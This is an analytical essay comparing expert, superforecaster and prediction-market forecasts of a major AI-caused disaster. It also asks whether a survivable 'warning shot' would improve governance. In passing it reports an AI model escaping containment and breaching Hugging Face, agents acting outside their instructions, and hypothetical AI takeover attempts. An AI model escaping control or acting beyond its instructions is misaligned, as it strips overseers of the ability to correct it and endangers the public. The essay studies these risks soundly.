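# When the next major AI-driven shock might come, and whether a survivable one would help or hinder governance

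## What counts as an AI-driven shock, and what people disagree about

An AI-driven shock is a sudden event that causes serious harm or alarm, draws governments' attention, and is widely blamed on artificial intelligence. Experts and forecasters who have studied the matter tend to expect one within the next few decades. They disagree about the date, and more sharply about the aftermath. Some think a disaster that society survives would bring about the coordinated action that people have failed to achieve through argument. Others expect hurried rules, wrong lessons, or a race among companies and states to deploy first.

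A pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus would be a shock. So would a week-long blackout in several cities caused by an error by an AI system running a power grid. The blackout would also be a survivable shock, meaning that governments and societies could still act afterwards and change course. After a bad enough pandemic, they might not be able to. A near miss is an event that crosses a safety boundary and does little or no harm. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the episode as adding to the debate about what can go wrong. Writers on AI safety call a survivable shock or a near miss a "warning shot" if it reveals a larger danger ahead.

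### How much harm forecasters ask about

Forecasters have to write down what counts as a shock before they can estimate its probability. They call these written rules resolution criteria, and the ones in use for AI disasters differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). Its survey for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, run in May and June 2026, asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* uses a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, and a companion question uses 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts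 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk and counted an outcome as catastrophic at, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) asked about more than a million direct deaths in a single year and gave no dollar figure.

These pairs of numbers imply very different exchange rates between lives and money. On the prediction market Manifold, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* explicitly counts each death as $10 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold implies $2 billion per death, and that of Saeri and colleagues implies $100,000. An AI failure that caused a little over $100 billion in damage and killed nobody would meet both of the latter thresholds. A failure that killed 50 people and caused no financial damage would meet the Institute's threshold but fall short of Saeri and colleagues' by a factor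 of 20,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that the anchors at each level of their scale may not be equivalent.

Financial damage is also an ambiguous measure because it may or may not include falls in share prices. A reader commenting on *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a comparison of such questions on the web forum LessWrong, recalled that the sudden popularity of the Chinese model DeepSeek had moved the tech sector by roughly a trillion dollars. The Manifold question with the $1 billion threshold excludes this because it counts only direct damage, not falls in share prices, but two of the other questions in the comparison do not explicitly exclude it.

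The criteria also differ on who or what must be at fault. The Metaculus questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, so they exclude disasters that a person orders an AI to cause and disasters that come from careless supervision. Another Manifold question, on a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, includes misuse and use in war. Traders gave that question a higher probability than they gave to a disaster killing 100,000. The two probabilities are compatible because the smaller disaster had to come from the AI's own malice, recklessness or poor judgement, and economic damage could not trigger it. Samotsvety let one event count under several headings, so a biological weapon invented by AI and used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore publish very different probabilities for an "AI disaster".

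### Harm and political effect

These thresholds all measure deaths and financial losses, which are poor guides to what governments notice. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay that supports halting development of the most capable general AI models, compares two cyberattacks that predate capable AI agents. In 2015 attackers compromised three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. The attack was sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the operator suspended deliveries, drivers queued and panic-bought, and the White House stepped in. The essay infers that visible disruption to daily life matters more than technical sophistication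 or physical damage. Two cases in different countries, one already in an armed conflict, are too few to establish this, but they show that the more destructive attack can attract less attention.

COVID-19 is a far larger example of the same gap. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* puts its toll at 15 to 35 million extra deaths, and finds that governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean indoor air. But governments sometimes act on alarm alone. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, although no AI disaster had reached the 50-death threshold used in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The institute reported the ban shortly after the survey closed.

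Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden harmful event that moves an issue up the public agenda. Thomas Birkland, who studied the politics of disasters in the 1990s, added that such an event is relatively rare, concentrates its harm on a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at practically the same time. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described the "policy window" as a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. A disaster supplies the problem and perhaps some of the will, but not the proposal, so *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* predicts that policymakers will adopt whatever policy is already drafted and looks easy.

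### Four routes to a shock

The most familiar route is an accident, in which an AI system does its job badly and nobody intended the result. Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often expected a major harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Accidents raise the question of what counts as AI. When a LessWrong user asked in 2021 *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, one person suggested MCAS, the automatic flight-control software on Boeing aircraft that many people blame for more than 100 deaths, but wondered how much "AI" there was in it.

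Deliberate misuse is the route in which a person wields the system as a weapon. It has already produced incidents short of a shock. In 2025 and 2026 someone used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take large amounts of private data, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code terminal.)

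Agents can also act outside their instructions. In these cases nobody orders the harmful step, and the system may take it because it is very effective rather than because it malfunctions. The Hugging Face breach is an example. If the people responsible for such a system cannot stop or correct it in time, the result is a loss of control.

Finally, harm can accumulate slowly, and it becomes a shock only if some event makes the damage visible all at once. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure. Not all of that involved AI. But even if AI-driven fraud came to account for half of it, ten times the $1 billion threshold in the Manifold question, it would not meet the question's criteria, which cover a single event and exclude cumulative damage from many. *Warning Shots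 for AI Existential Risk* calls the political version of this "frog boiling", after the frog that fails to notice the water warming, and gives armed robots as an example. Police drones dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024, and Ukrainian machines have since captured positions without infantry, but no single step drew global attention.

The routes overlap. Saeri and colleagues put misuse of AI as a weapon and harm from dangerous capabilities in separate categories, but concede that an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon would plausibly belong in both. The distinction still matters because the route affects whom people blame. If a hostile state used AI to attack a power grid, the public might blame that state and barely think about the software. If an AI agent attacked a grid without orders from anyone, the developer would have fewer others to blame.

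### From "fire alarm" to "warning shot"

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. Groups of three students answered questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke, and five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported it. In later variations, a student alone responded 75% of the time, while a student beside two actors feigning indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt about the fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He predicted that artificial general intelligence,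 meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would never have such an alarm, because every sign of its approach would be open to argument.

That essay was about the approach of a technology and whether researchers would start work on its dangers in time. By 2020 the discussion had turned to disasters. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of governments, AI researchers and other relevant actors substantially more worried about existential risks from AI. By "substantial" he meant that more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive would change their minds. His example was an AI about as clever as a very smart politician that tries to take over the world and gets only as far as North Korea before someone stops it. He thought such cases unlikely, since an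 AI able to frighten people would usually be able either to win or to wait. One reader replied that the bar was so high that even COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot about pandemics. The same reader expected plenty of lesser scandals, such as AI employees embezzling funds and AI soldiers deserting.

The search for events that might serve as alarms led directly to forecasting. The LessWrong user who asked about small-scale disasters in 2021 wanted "fire-alarm scenarios" and was drafting a forecast question about 100 deaths or $1 billion by 2032, the same figures that Metaculus uses. The forecast question counted casualties, although the original concern was what would change minds. By 2022 how people would react had become a prominent question too. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) observed that conversations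 about the odds of an AI takeover often came to center on how people would respond to warning signs. That October Nate Soares of MIRI published *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), which treated COVID-19 as a test that governments had failed. By 2024 critics on the same forums were objecting to the term "warning shot". They pointed out that nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so one observer sees a warning and another concludes that the danger was overblown.

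### The disagreement about governance

People who think a survivable shock would help argue that governments are reactive. Officials will commit money and political capital after seeing a failure when they would not do so on a forecast, and a public event gives them a political justification that an expert's letter cannot. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that such an event is more plausible than early writers on AI safety assumed, because AI abilities have turned out uneven and progress may be gradual, so a system could misbehave in public before any system can do irreparable damage. Engineers could also learn from a real failure, as investigators do from air crashes. Governments have acted quickly and on a large scale before. Commenters replying to Soares cited the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of the Y2K computer bug, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through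 which the United States helped to secure the former Soviet arsenal. On this view, people who have drafted good laws beforehand should expect a chance to get them passed.

The opposing view is that a disaster mild enough to survive will teach the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say a superintelligence would leave no survivors to warn, so any warning must come from a much weaker system, and the public will draw conclusions about weak systems. If a terrorist used AI to build a pathogen, AI companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself. COVID-19 did not bring a global end to research that makes viruses more dangerous, and may have made the subject harder to address by politicising it. American officials who already wanted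 to topple Iraq's government used the September 2001 attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. Meanwhile, expecting a clearer warning later gives everyone a reason to put off acting, and each new incident seems less strange than the one before.

Much of this argument conflates three questions that need different evidence: how likely a shock is by a given date, whether governments and companies would act if one came, and whether their actions would reduce the danger. The chance that a shock leads to useful action by some date is the product of these three probabilities, each assuming the previous steps have happened, so a 50% chance at each step gives a one-in-eight chance overall. Someone can therefore be nearly certain of a disaster by 2035 and still expect nothing good to come of it. Whether a shock would help or hinder governance also depends on what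 rules governments would have adopted without it, which neither camp often spells out.

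## Forecasts by expert panels and prediction markets

The forecast most relevant to when a shock might come is from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey series run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would meet the institute's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

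### The chance by 2031 and by 2035

Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that the event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035. Because these forecasts assume that the event happens, the overall chance for each year is the forecast multiplied by the chance that the event ever happens. The experts put that chance at 62%, which gives about 15% by 2031 (62% × 25%) and 31% by 2035 (62% × 50%). The superforecasters' answers give 17.5% and 35%.

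Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of an event by 2050 at 20%, 62% and 90%, and the chance that it comes by 2035, if it comes, at 10%, 50% and 80%. The medians are 62% and 50%, and their product is 31%. But if the forecasters' pairs of answers were 20% and 50%, 62% and 80%, and 90% and 10%, their own forecasts for 2035 would be 10%, 50% and 9%, with a median of 10%. With other pairings of the same answers, the median can be as high as 45%. The real figure for LEAP's experts is probably nearer to 31% than to 10% or 45%, since a larger panel is less likely to have such an extreme pairing, but it could easily be five or ten points off.

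Taken at face value, the products imply a fairly steady risk. If no event has happened yet, the chance of one in the next year is about 3% until 2031, 5% in the early 2030s and 4% from then until 2050. The risk hardly grows, which is a little odd given how fast AI is changing. It may look steady because the panel combines people who expect a disaster soon with people who expect AI to remain a modest tool for decades.

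### What kind of event the panel has in mind

Forecasters named infrastructure errors and cyberattacks most often as causes, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, and then by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. This order matters for governance because regulators can treat an AI controller that blacks out a city as a faulty product, whereas if a military system kills 50 civilians by mistake, the government that deployed it would also have to write the new rules.

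Fifty deaths may also be too few to change government policy. A single ferry or bus accident can kill that many people, and it usually leads to an inquiry. Boeing's flight-control software MCAS would have met LEAP's threshold twice if it counted as AI. The 31% figure therefore probably overstates the chance of an event by 2035 whose harm changes policy, but it also leaves out events that alarm governments without hurting anyone.

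Forecasters think most of the disasters they expect would be survivable. In the same wave, the institute asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI leads to the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow until 2030 and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance of this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI comes to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Experts gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050, more than twelve times the chance they gave the larger one even under rapid progress.

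Part of that gap comes from beliefs about how people would respond. Some forecasters wrote that they expected warning events to lead to protective mandates before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are wrong, their figures for the larger catastrophe are too low. These low figures also aren't independent evidence that a survivable shock would help, because some forecasters assumed it would when they made their estimates.

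### Criticism of LEAP's wording

LEAP's first report, published in November 2025, drew criticism for how it asked about AI progress. The survey described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for 2030, and asked respondents to predict how many panelists would eventually choose each one as the best match for reality. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the slow scenario was already extremely ambitious. It had AI doing about half of all freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and making a three-minute song that listeners would rate as highly as a major label's. No scenario had AI more or less stagnating, so the choices may have nudged respondents towards expecting fast progress. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that "best match" covers anything slower than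 the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true.

Another of Bouchard's objections led the institute to change its report. The institute had written that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but respondents had predicted the share of panelists who would pick each scenario, not the probability of the scenario. Someone 51% sure that 30% of the panel would pick the slow scenario and someone 99% sure of it would both write down 30%. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that reality most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

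None of this affects the 62%, because the question about a harm event asked for a probability and defined the event by deaths and dollars. The catastrophe forecasts are more likely to be affected because they depend on scenarios that are again called "slow" and "rapid". If the slow scenario still assumes substantial progress, the experts' 1% by 2050 is not a forecast for a world where AI stalls.

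Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Murphy considered this a problem specific to measuring low probabilities. That seems right, and it is a reason to trust the 62% more than the 0.08%. But wording can affect ordinary forecasts too. In a survey of AI researchers that Bouchard mentions, the median date for human-level AI moved by 69 years when the question asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks".

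### The Delphi study and its 18 risks

The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted gave higher probabilities to outcomes that look far worse. In this Delphi study, experts answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions.

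For each of the 24 risks, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how bad they thought the harm would be by late 2030. They did this once for a world in which companies and governments add no new safeguards, and once for one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The experts rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

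In the Delphi study, the average estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 with no new safeguards was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the centralization of power and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). LEAP's experts put the chance of an event by 2031 at about 15%, even though their threshold was only 50 deaths and the Delphi study's example of a catastrophe was more than a million.

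Overlap between the risks explains much of the difference. If two companies race to deploy first, one of them releases a model that is very good at hacking, and criminals use it to bring down a payment network, that single catastrophe belongs under competition, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. If the 18 risks were really three independent dangers of 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 27%. If they overlapped completely, it would equal the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn in a footnote that the outcomes are probably correlated and that readers should not infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe.

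But overlap cannot bring the figure below 21.5%, which is still above LEAP's 15%, so something else must explain the remaining gap. One reason is that the Delphi study can count an event as a catastrophe even if it kills no one and costs nothing. The study's public summary, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists ten areas of harm, including privacy, democratic norms, and human and civil rights. A worldwide collapse of democracy would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but would not, by itself, count in LEAP.

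The Delphi study also allowed harm to build up over five years, while LEAP asked about an event. Losses of $100 billion are much easier to reach by accumulation. Five years of cybercrime losses at the level the FBI recorded for 2025 would exceed that amount. In a rapid-progress world, LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that such losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031. Few of the individual crimes would make the news. When Saeri and colleagues tested their scale, they had to raise the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks were already costing more than the lower figure every year. One participant thought the approach was "severely flawed" for a related reason, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. If 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 each lose a year's work to AI, the damage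 already exceeds $1 million, the scale's original threshold for "substantial" financial harm. Similarly, two million people losing a year's pay at that level would count as a $100 billion catastrophe, even if the rest of society gained.

Saeri and colleagues' estimates may also be higher because they reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reported medians. They let experts nominate themselves, and acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They cite research in which subject experts gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. On LEAP's harm question, however, superforecasters were eight points above the experts, so that pattern may not hold for smaller disasters.

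The Delphi study is therefore a poor guide to the date of a sudden event, but it is more useful for judging whether action would help. When the experts assumed pragmatic safeguards, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell from about 21% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and by ten points, to 7%, for competition. No risk fell below 5%. The experts therefore expected such safeguards to remove somewhat less than half of the danger in the areas most likely to produce a shock. However, the survey did not specify the safeguards, and the experts may have pictured quite different ones.

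### Metaculus and Manifold

Forecasters on public websites expect a disaster sooner than LEAP's panel does. Anyone can submit a probability on Metaculus. Manifold users trade on the answer with play money, and the price serves as the probability.

Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether such a disaster would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. Copies of that page from October and November 2025 also show newer forecasts for the two Metaculus questions on AI malfunctions before 2032. On one, 141 forecasters put the chance of an event with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage at 80%. On the other, 41 forecasters put the chance of an event with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage at 40%.

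Both medians had risen. An older copy of the Metaculus question with the lower threshold had a median of 75% from 135 forecasters. The question with the higher threshold had a median of 25% from 36 forecasters in December 2024. That median then rose 15 points while the number of forecasters grew by five, which suggests that a few people can change it substantially.

The 80% is fairly easy to reconcile with LEAP's forecast, because a billion dollars is a hundredth of LEAP's financial threshold and a software failure at a large bank or airline could plausibly do that much damage. The 40% is harder to reconcile. A malfunction that kills 1,000 people or does $200 billion in damage would also meet LEAP's thresholds, and LEAP's question allows causes other than malfunction. Anyone who gives the rarer event 40% before 2032 should therefore give LEAP's event at least 40% over the same period, far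 more than the 15% or so that LEAP's experts implied. The two groups disagree, unless Metaculus forecasters are counting losses that LEAP would not, such as falls in share prices. LEAP deserves more weight here because its forecasts are more recent and the Metaculus group is 41 volunteers who chose to answer a question about AI disasters. The Metaculus forecast still deserves some weight, since skilled forecasters may well be among the 41 and LEAP's experts do not have a long record on questions of this kind either.

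Manifold's question on $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths gives odds year by year. The latest values, from July 2025, come from 70 traders:

| Event occurs by the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% |
| 2026 | 34% |
| 2027 | 45% |
| 2028 | 53% |
| 2029 | 55% |
| 2030 | 71% |

These probabilities are cumulative, so the chance that the first such incident happens in a given year is the difference between neighbouring rows. Dividing that difference by the probability that no incident happened in earlier years gives the chance for that year if none has happened yet. This is 4% for 2029 (2 points out of 47) and 36% for 2030 (16 out of 45). Nobody has a good reason to think that 2030 will be about nine times as dangerous as 2029. More likely, too few people traded on each year to make the prices consistent. The odds on *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* are informative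 about the general level of risk but not about how it is spread across years. The prices also predate everything that AI agents did in 2026.

The forecasting group Samotsvety published a combined estimate of 9.7% for the chance of an AI calamity with more than a million deaths, but its forecasters disagreed widely. Their individual estimates were 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. The group combined them using a kind of geometric mean; the ordinary average is about 17% and the median is 13%. One forecaster multiplied a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years by a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, which gives 28%. Another admitted wavering between 0.2% and 20%.

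Markets with very few traders can produce stranger results. Manifold hosts a question by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini about the worst damage that AI will do within three days by 2027, counted in thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. In December 2025 Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* had three traders. They put a 64% chance on the lowest range, fewer than 100 deaths or less than $100 million, yet the page displayed an expected toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. Nearly all of that average came from the 5% chance they gave to the top range, which has no upper limit, so it is almost no guide to what will probably happen.

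### What counts as "caused by AI"

A disaster usually has several causes, so question writers have to specify how much of the blame must fall on AI. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* requires that the incident follow directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output and would not have happened without the AI. The system must also be fairly advanced, so an ordinary software bug or a text-recognition program does not qualify. Qualifying examples include the crash of an aircraft that an AI was flying, the collapse of a building that an AI designed, and a chatbot that talks 100 people into suicide.

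Cases in which a person and an AI act together are the hardest to judge. In February 2025 the question's creator said that an event counts if someone tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the detailed planning to it, but not if the AI only helps with research. The creator would cancel the question if a deepfake campaign fell in between.

Other questions use different criteria. Carlini's depends on whether the AI was the primary cause, which can be read as a matter of legal or moral fault. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control*, which covers 2026, excludes human misuse, systems operating as designed, and damage below $100 million.

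Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to extort money from an electricity company. The agent chooses the method, breaks in and causes a blackout that does $2 billion in damage. Under the rules for Manifold's $1 billion question, this counts because the agent did the planning. Under the loss-of-control rules, it probably does not, because a human misused the system. On Metaculus, it depends on whether the agent did anything its developers would call unexpected. On Carlini's test, a court would probably hold the criminal responsible. Yet the public might well think of it as a blackout caused by an AI, and the political effect would depend on that perception.

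Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* requires an official report or a major news organisation to blame AI for the deaths by the end of 2035. This is closer to the definition of a shock than the other questions are, since a shock has to be widely blamed on AI. The market price implied a 70% probability in December 2025, but there were only three traders, so the figure is little more than their opinion. A larger panel could usefully answer the same question.

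### Predictions by named researchers

Named researchers more often predict when AI will gain particular abilities than when it will cause a disaster. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 30 December 2025) gives a long list of probabilities but does not date any single disaster, although Ren and Khoja believe that humans "may not be around long" to enjoy the benefits of superhuman science. Several of their predictions bear on how soon a shock might come and how governments would react.

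They gave a 65% chance that by the end of 2027 some company would have an AI that works like a remote employee, joining a firm and carrying out projects that take a person weeks. They gave the same chance that by the end of 2028 AI systems would run nearly all the operations of a business with at least ten human employees and more than $10 million in yearly revenue. If they are right, AI systems will be making far more decisions by then, and far more of those decisions could go badly wrong.

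They also expected AI to become politically important with or without a disaster. They gave an 85% chance that AI would be at least as big a political issue as abortion by the end of 2028, and a 45% chance that AI or automation would be among American voters' five most important issues before the 2028 election. At the time, they estimated that AI ranked around thirtieth. The figures suggest that they expected loud public argument about AI to come before AI decided many people's votes. If so, by the time of a shock in 2028, the public would already have opinions about AI, and the parties might already have taken sides.

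### Forecasts of the response

LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster both saw a 50% chance that by 2030 safety concerns would lead the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union to restrict a developer's first release of an AI system to the public. For the experts, the chance was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The US directive of June 2026 on Anthropic's models did not count, because the company had already released them.

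Combined with the harm question, this forecast implies that governments will probably not wait for a disaster. If there is a 50% chance of a restriction by 2030 and only about a 15% chance of a qualifying disaster by 2031, then at least 35 of those 50 percentage points, or more than two-thirds, must come from futures in which a government acts without such a disaster. The same warning about combining medians applies here. A smaller incident could still prompt a restriction, as could a company's announcement that it had built something dangerous.

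The forecasters' written reasons fit this reading. Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level, and enforcement powers under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, neither argument centres on a disaster. A restriction on one release is also a modest step, and the forecast covers it whether it starts a lasting system of oversight or is a single order that a government drops a few weeks later.

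There is much less evidence about what happens after a disaster. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) made the best attempt to study this in *Conditional Trees*, written for the same institute. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and selected 13 to examine more closely. Eight superforecasters, who on average put the chance of extinction at 0.25%, then estimated how likely each of these events was and how likely extinction would be if that event happened.

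One of the questions combined an AI disaster with a failed response. It resolves as true if three things happen:

1. By 2050, AI systems cause more than a million deaths in a single incident, or in a related series of incidents within one year.
2. A panel of experts concludes that no human in control of the systems intended the deaths.
3. Within the next two years, a panel concludes that the world's response has reduced the chance of a similar incident over the following three years by less than 10%.

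The seven superforecasters who answered put the chance of this at 6%. On average, they said it would multiply their estimate of the chance of extinction by 23. By the study's main measure, this was the most informative question they rated, about 23 times as informative as the best of the popular questions the researchers took from existing websites. But one person's very strong reaction accounts for much of this result, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, and none of the differences between the 13 questions in the main survey was statistically significant.

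The 6% is the chance that a disaster happens and the response then fails, not the chance that the response fails if a disaster happens. A debate about governance needs the second figure. Nor can we tell whether the disaster or the failed response alarmed the superforecasters more, because the researchers did not ask them to consider the same disaster followed by an effective response. The less that scenario would have alarmed them, the more the quality of the response matters to them.

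Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) provides an estimate of the missing figure. In December 2024 its 22 forecasters gave a 69% chance that the policy response to such a disaster would be insufficient, with a range of 60% to 78%. As a rough check, if 69% of such disasters would meet an ineffective response, the superforecasters' 6% implies about a 9% chance of the disaster itself by 2050. That is plausible, but the calculation combines the answers of two small groups who may have had different ideas of an insufficient response. The 69% is still one of the few published numbers on the central dispute, and it supports the pessimists' side. It concerns a disaster at least 20,000 times as deadly as LEAP's threshold. Governments might try harder after a million deaths than after 50, but the problem might also be harder to fix.

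The experts interviewed for *Conditional Trees* also had more hopeful scenarios in mind, but these are difficult to capture in a forecasting question. One expert proposed a major AI disaster that leads the United States, China and others to coordinate very strongly on making AI safe. The resulting question was only whether, by 2050, there will be an international organisation with a budget of at least $20 million, both countries as members, and leaders who understand the risk of extinction. It does not mention a disaster, so it would resolve as true even if the two governments founded the organisation after a decade of talks in which no disaster occurred.

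Another expert imagined the opposite, a series of costly incidents that nobody knows how to prevent and that attract little political interest. The forecasting question based on this scenario resolves as true if an AI-caused event kills at least 200 people or does $2 billion in damage by 2040, and another follows at least two years later, by 2050. The second disaster is meant to indicate political neglect, but the question would also resolve as true if a government passed strict laws after the first disaster and then suffered an entirely different one three years later. McCaslin and colleagues included neither question in their main survey.

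## What incident records and near misses say about timing

Forecasters have no long series of AI disasters to learn from, but they do have records of smaller events. Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI, and during 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of real companies while the agents' developers were testing them. The number of recorded incidents is growing, but it is a poor guide to when a disaster will happen. Some people nevertheless treat the growth as a sign that one is close. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) quotes Nick Moës, who runs the policy nonprofit The Future Society. He said in December 2025 that this might be one of the last years in which an AI disaster was still preventable, and pointed to the "scale and growth of incidents".

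### How incident databases work

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of media reports. Its editors decide which reports to accept, group those about the same event, and give each event a number. People disagree about what counts as AI, so the editors lack the clear definitions that aviation investigators have, and they add to their rules as they meet new cases. By late 2026 the event numbers had reached at least 1846.

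New entries in the incident database have been arriving faster. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 from November 2025 to January 2026, and his later roundups count 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July. About 228 more had been added by late 2026. Some of that rise comes from the editors' own research. In the spring Atherton, an editor, searched Balkan news sites for incidents the database had missed. Reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo then led him to search older local news coverage. About 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

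The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated collection, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service supplies about 1,000 AI-related events a day, each a cluster of articles about the same story. A small language model discards the events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The models then classify the individual articles, and if most get a different label from the event, the event takes that label. The system gathers articles on an event for only four days, so later coverage may end up as a separate entry.

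The OECD monitor listed about 14,557 incidents and hazards in late April 2026 and about 17,629 by mid-September, an increase of roughly 22 entries a day. The OECD itself describes the rate as 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The newest entry in September was a warning about AI from China's minister of state security, presumably included as a hazard.

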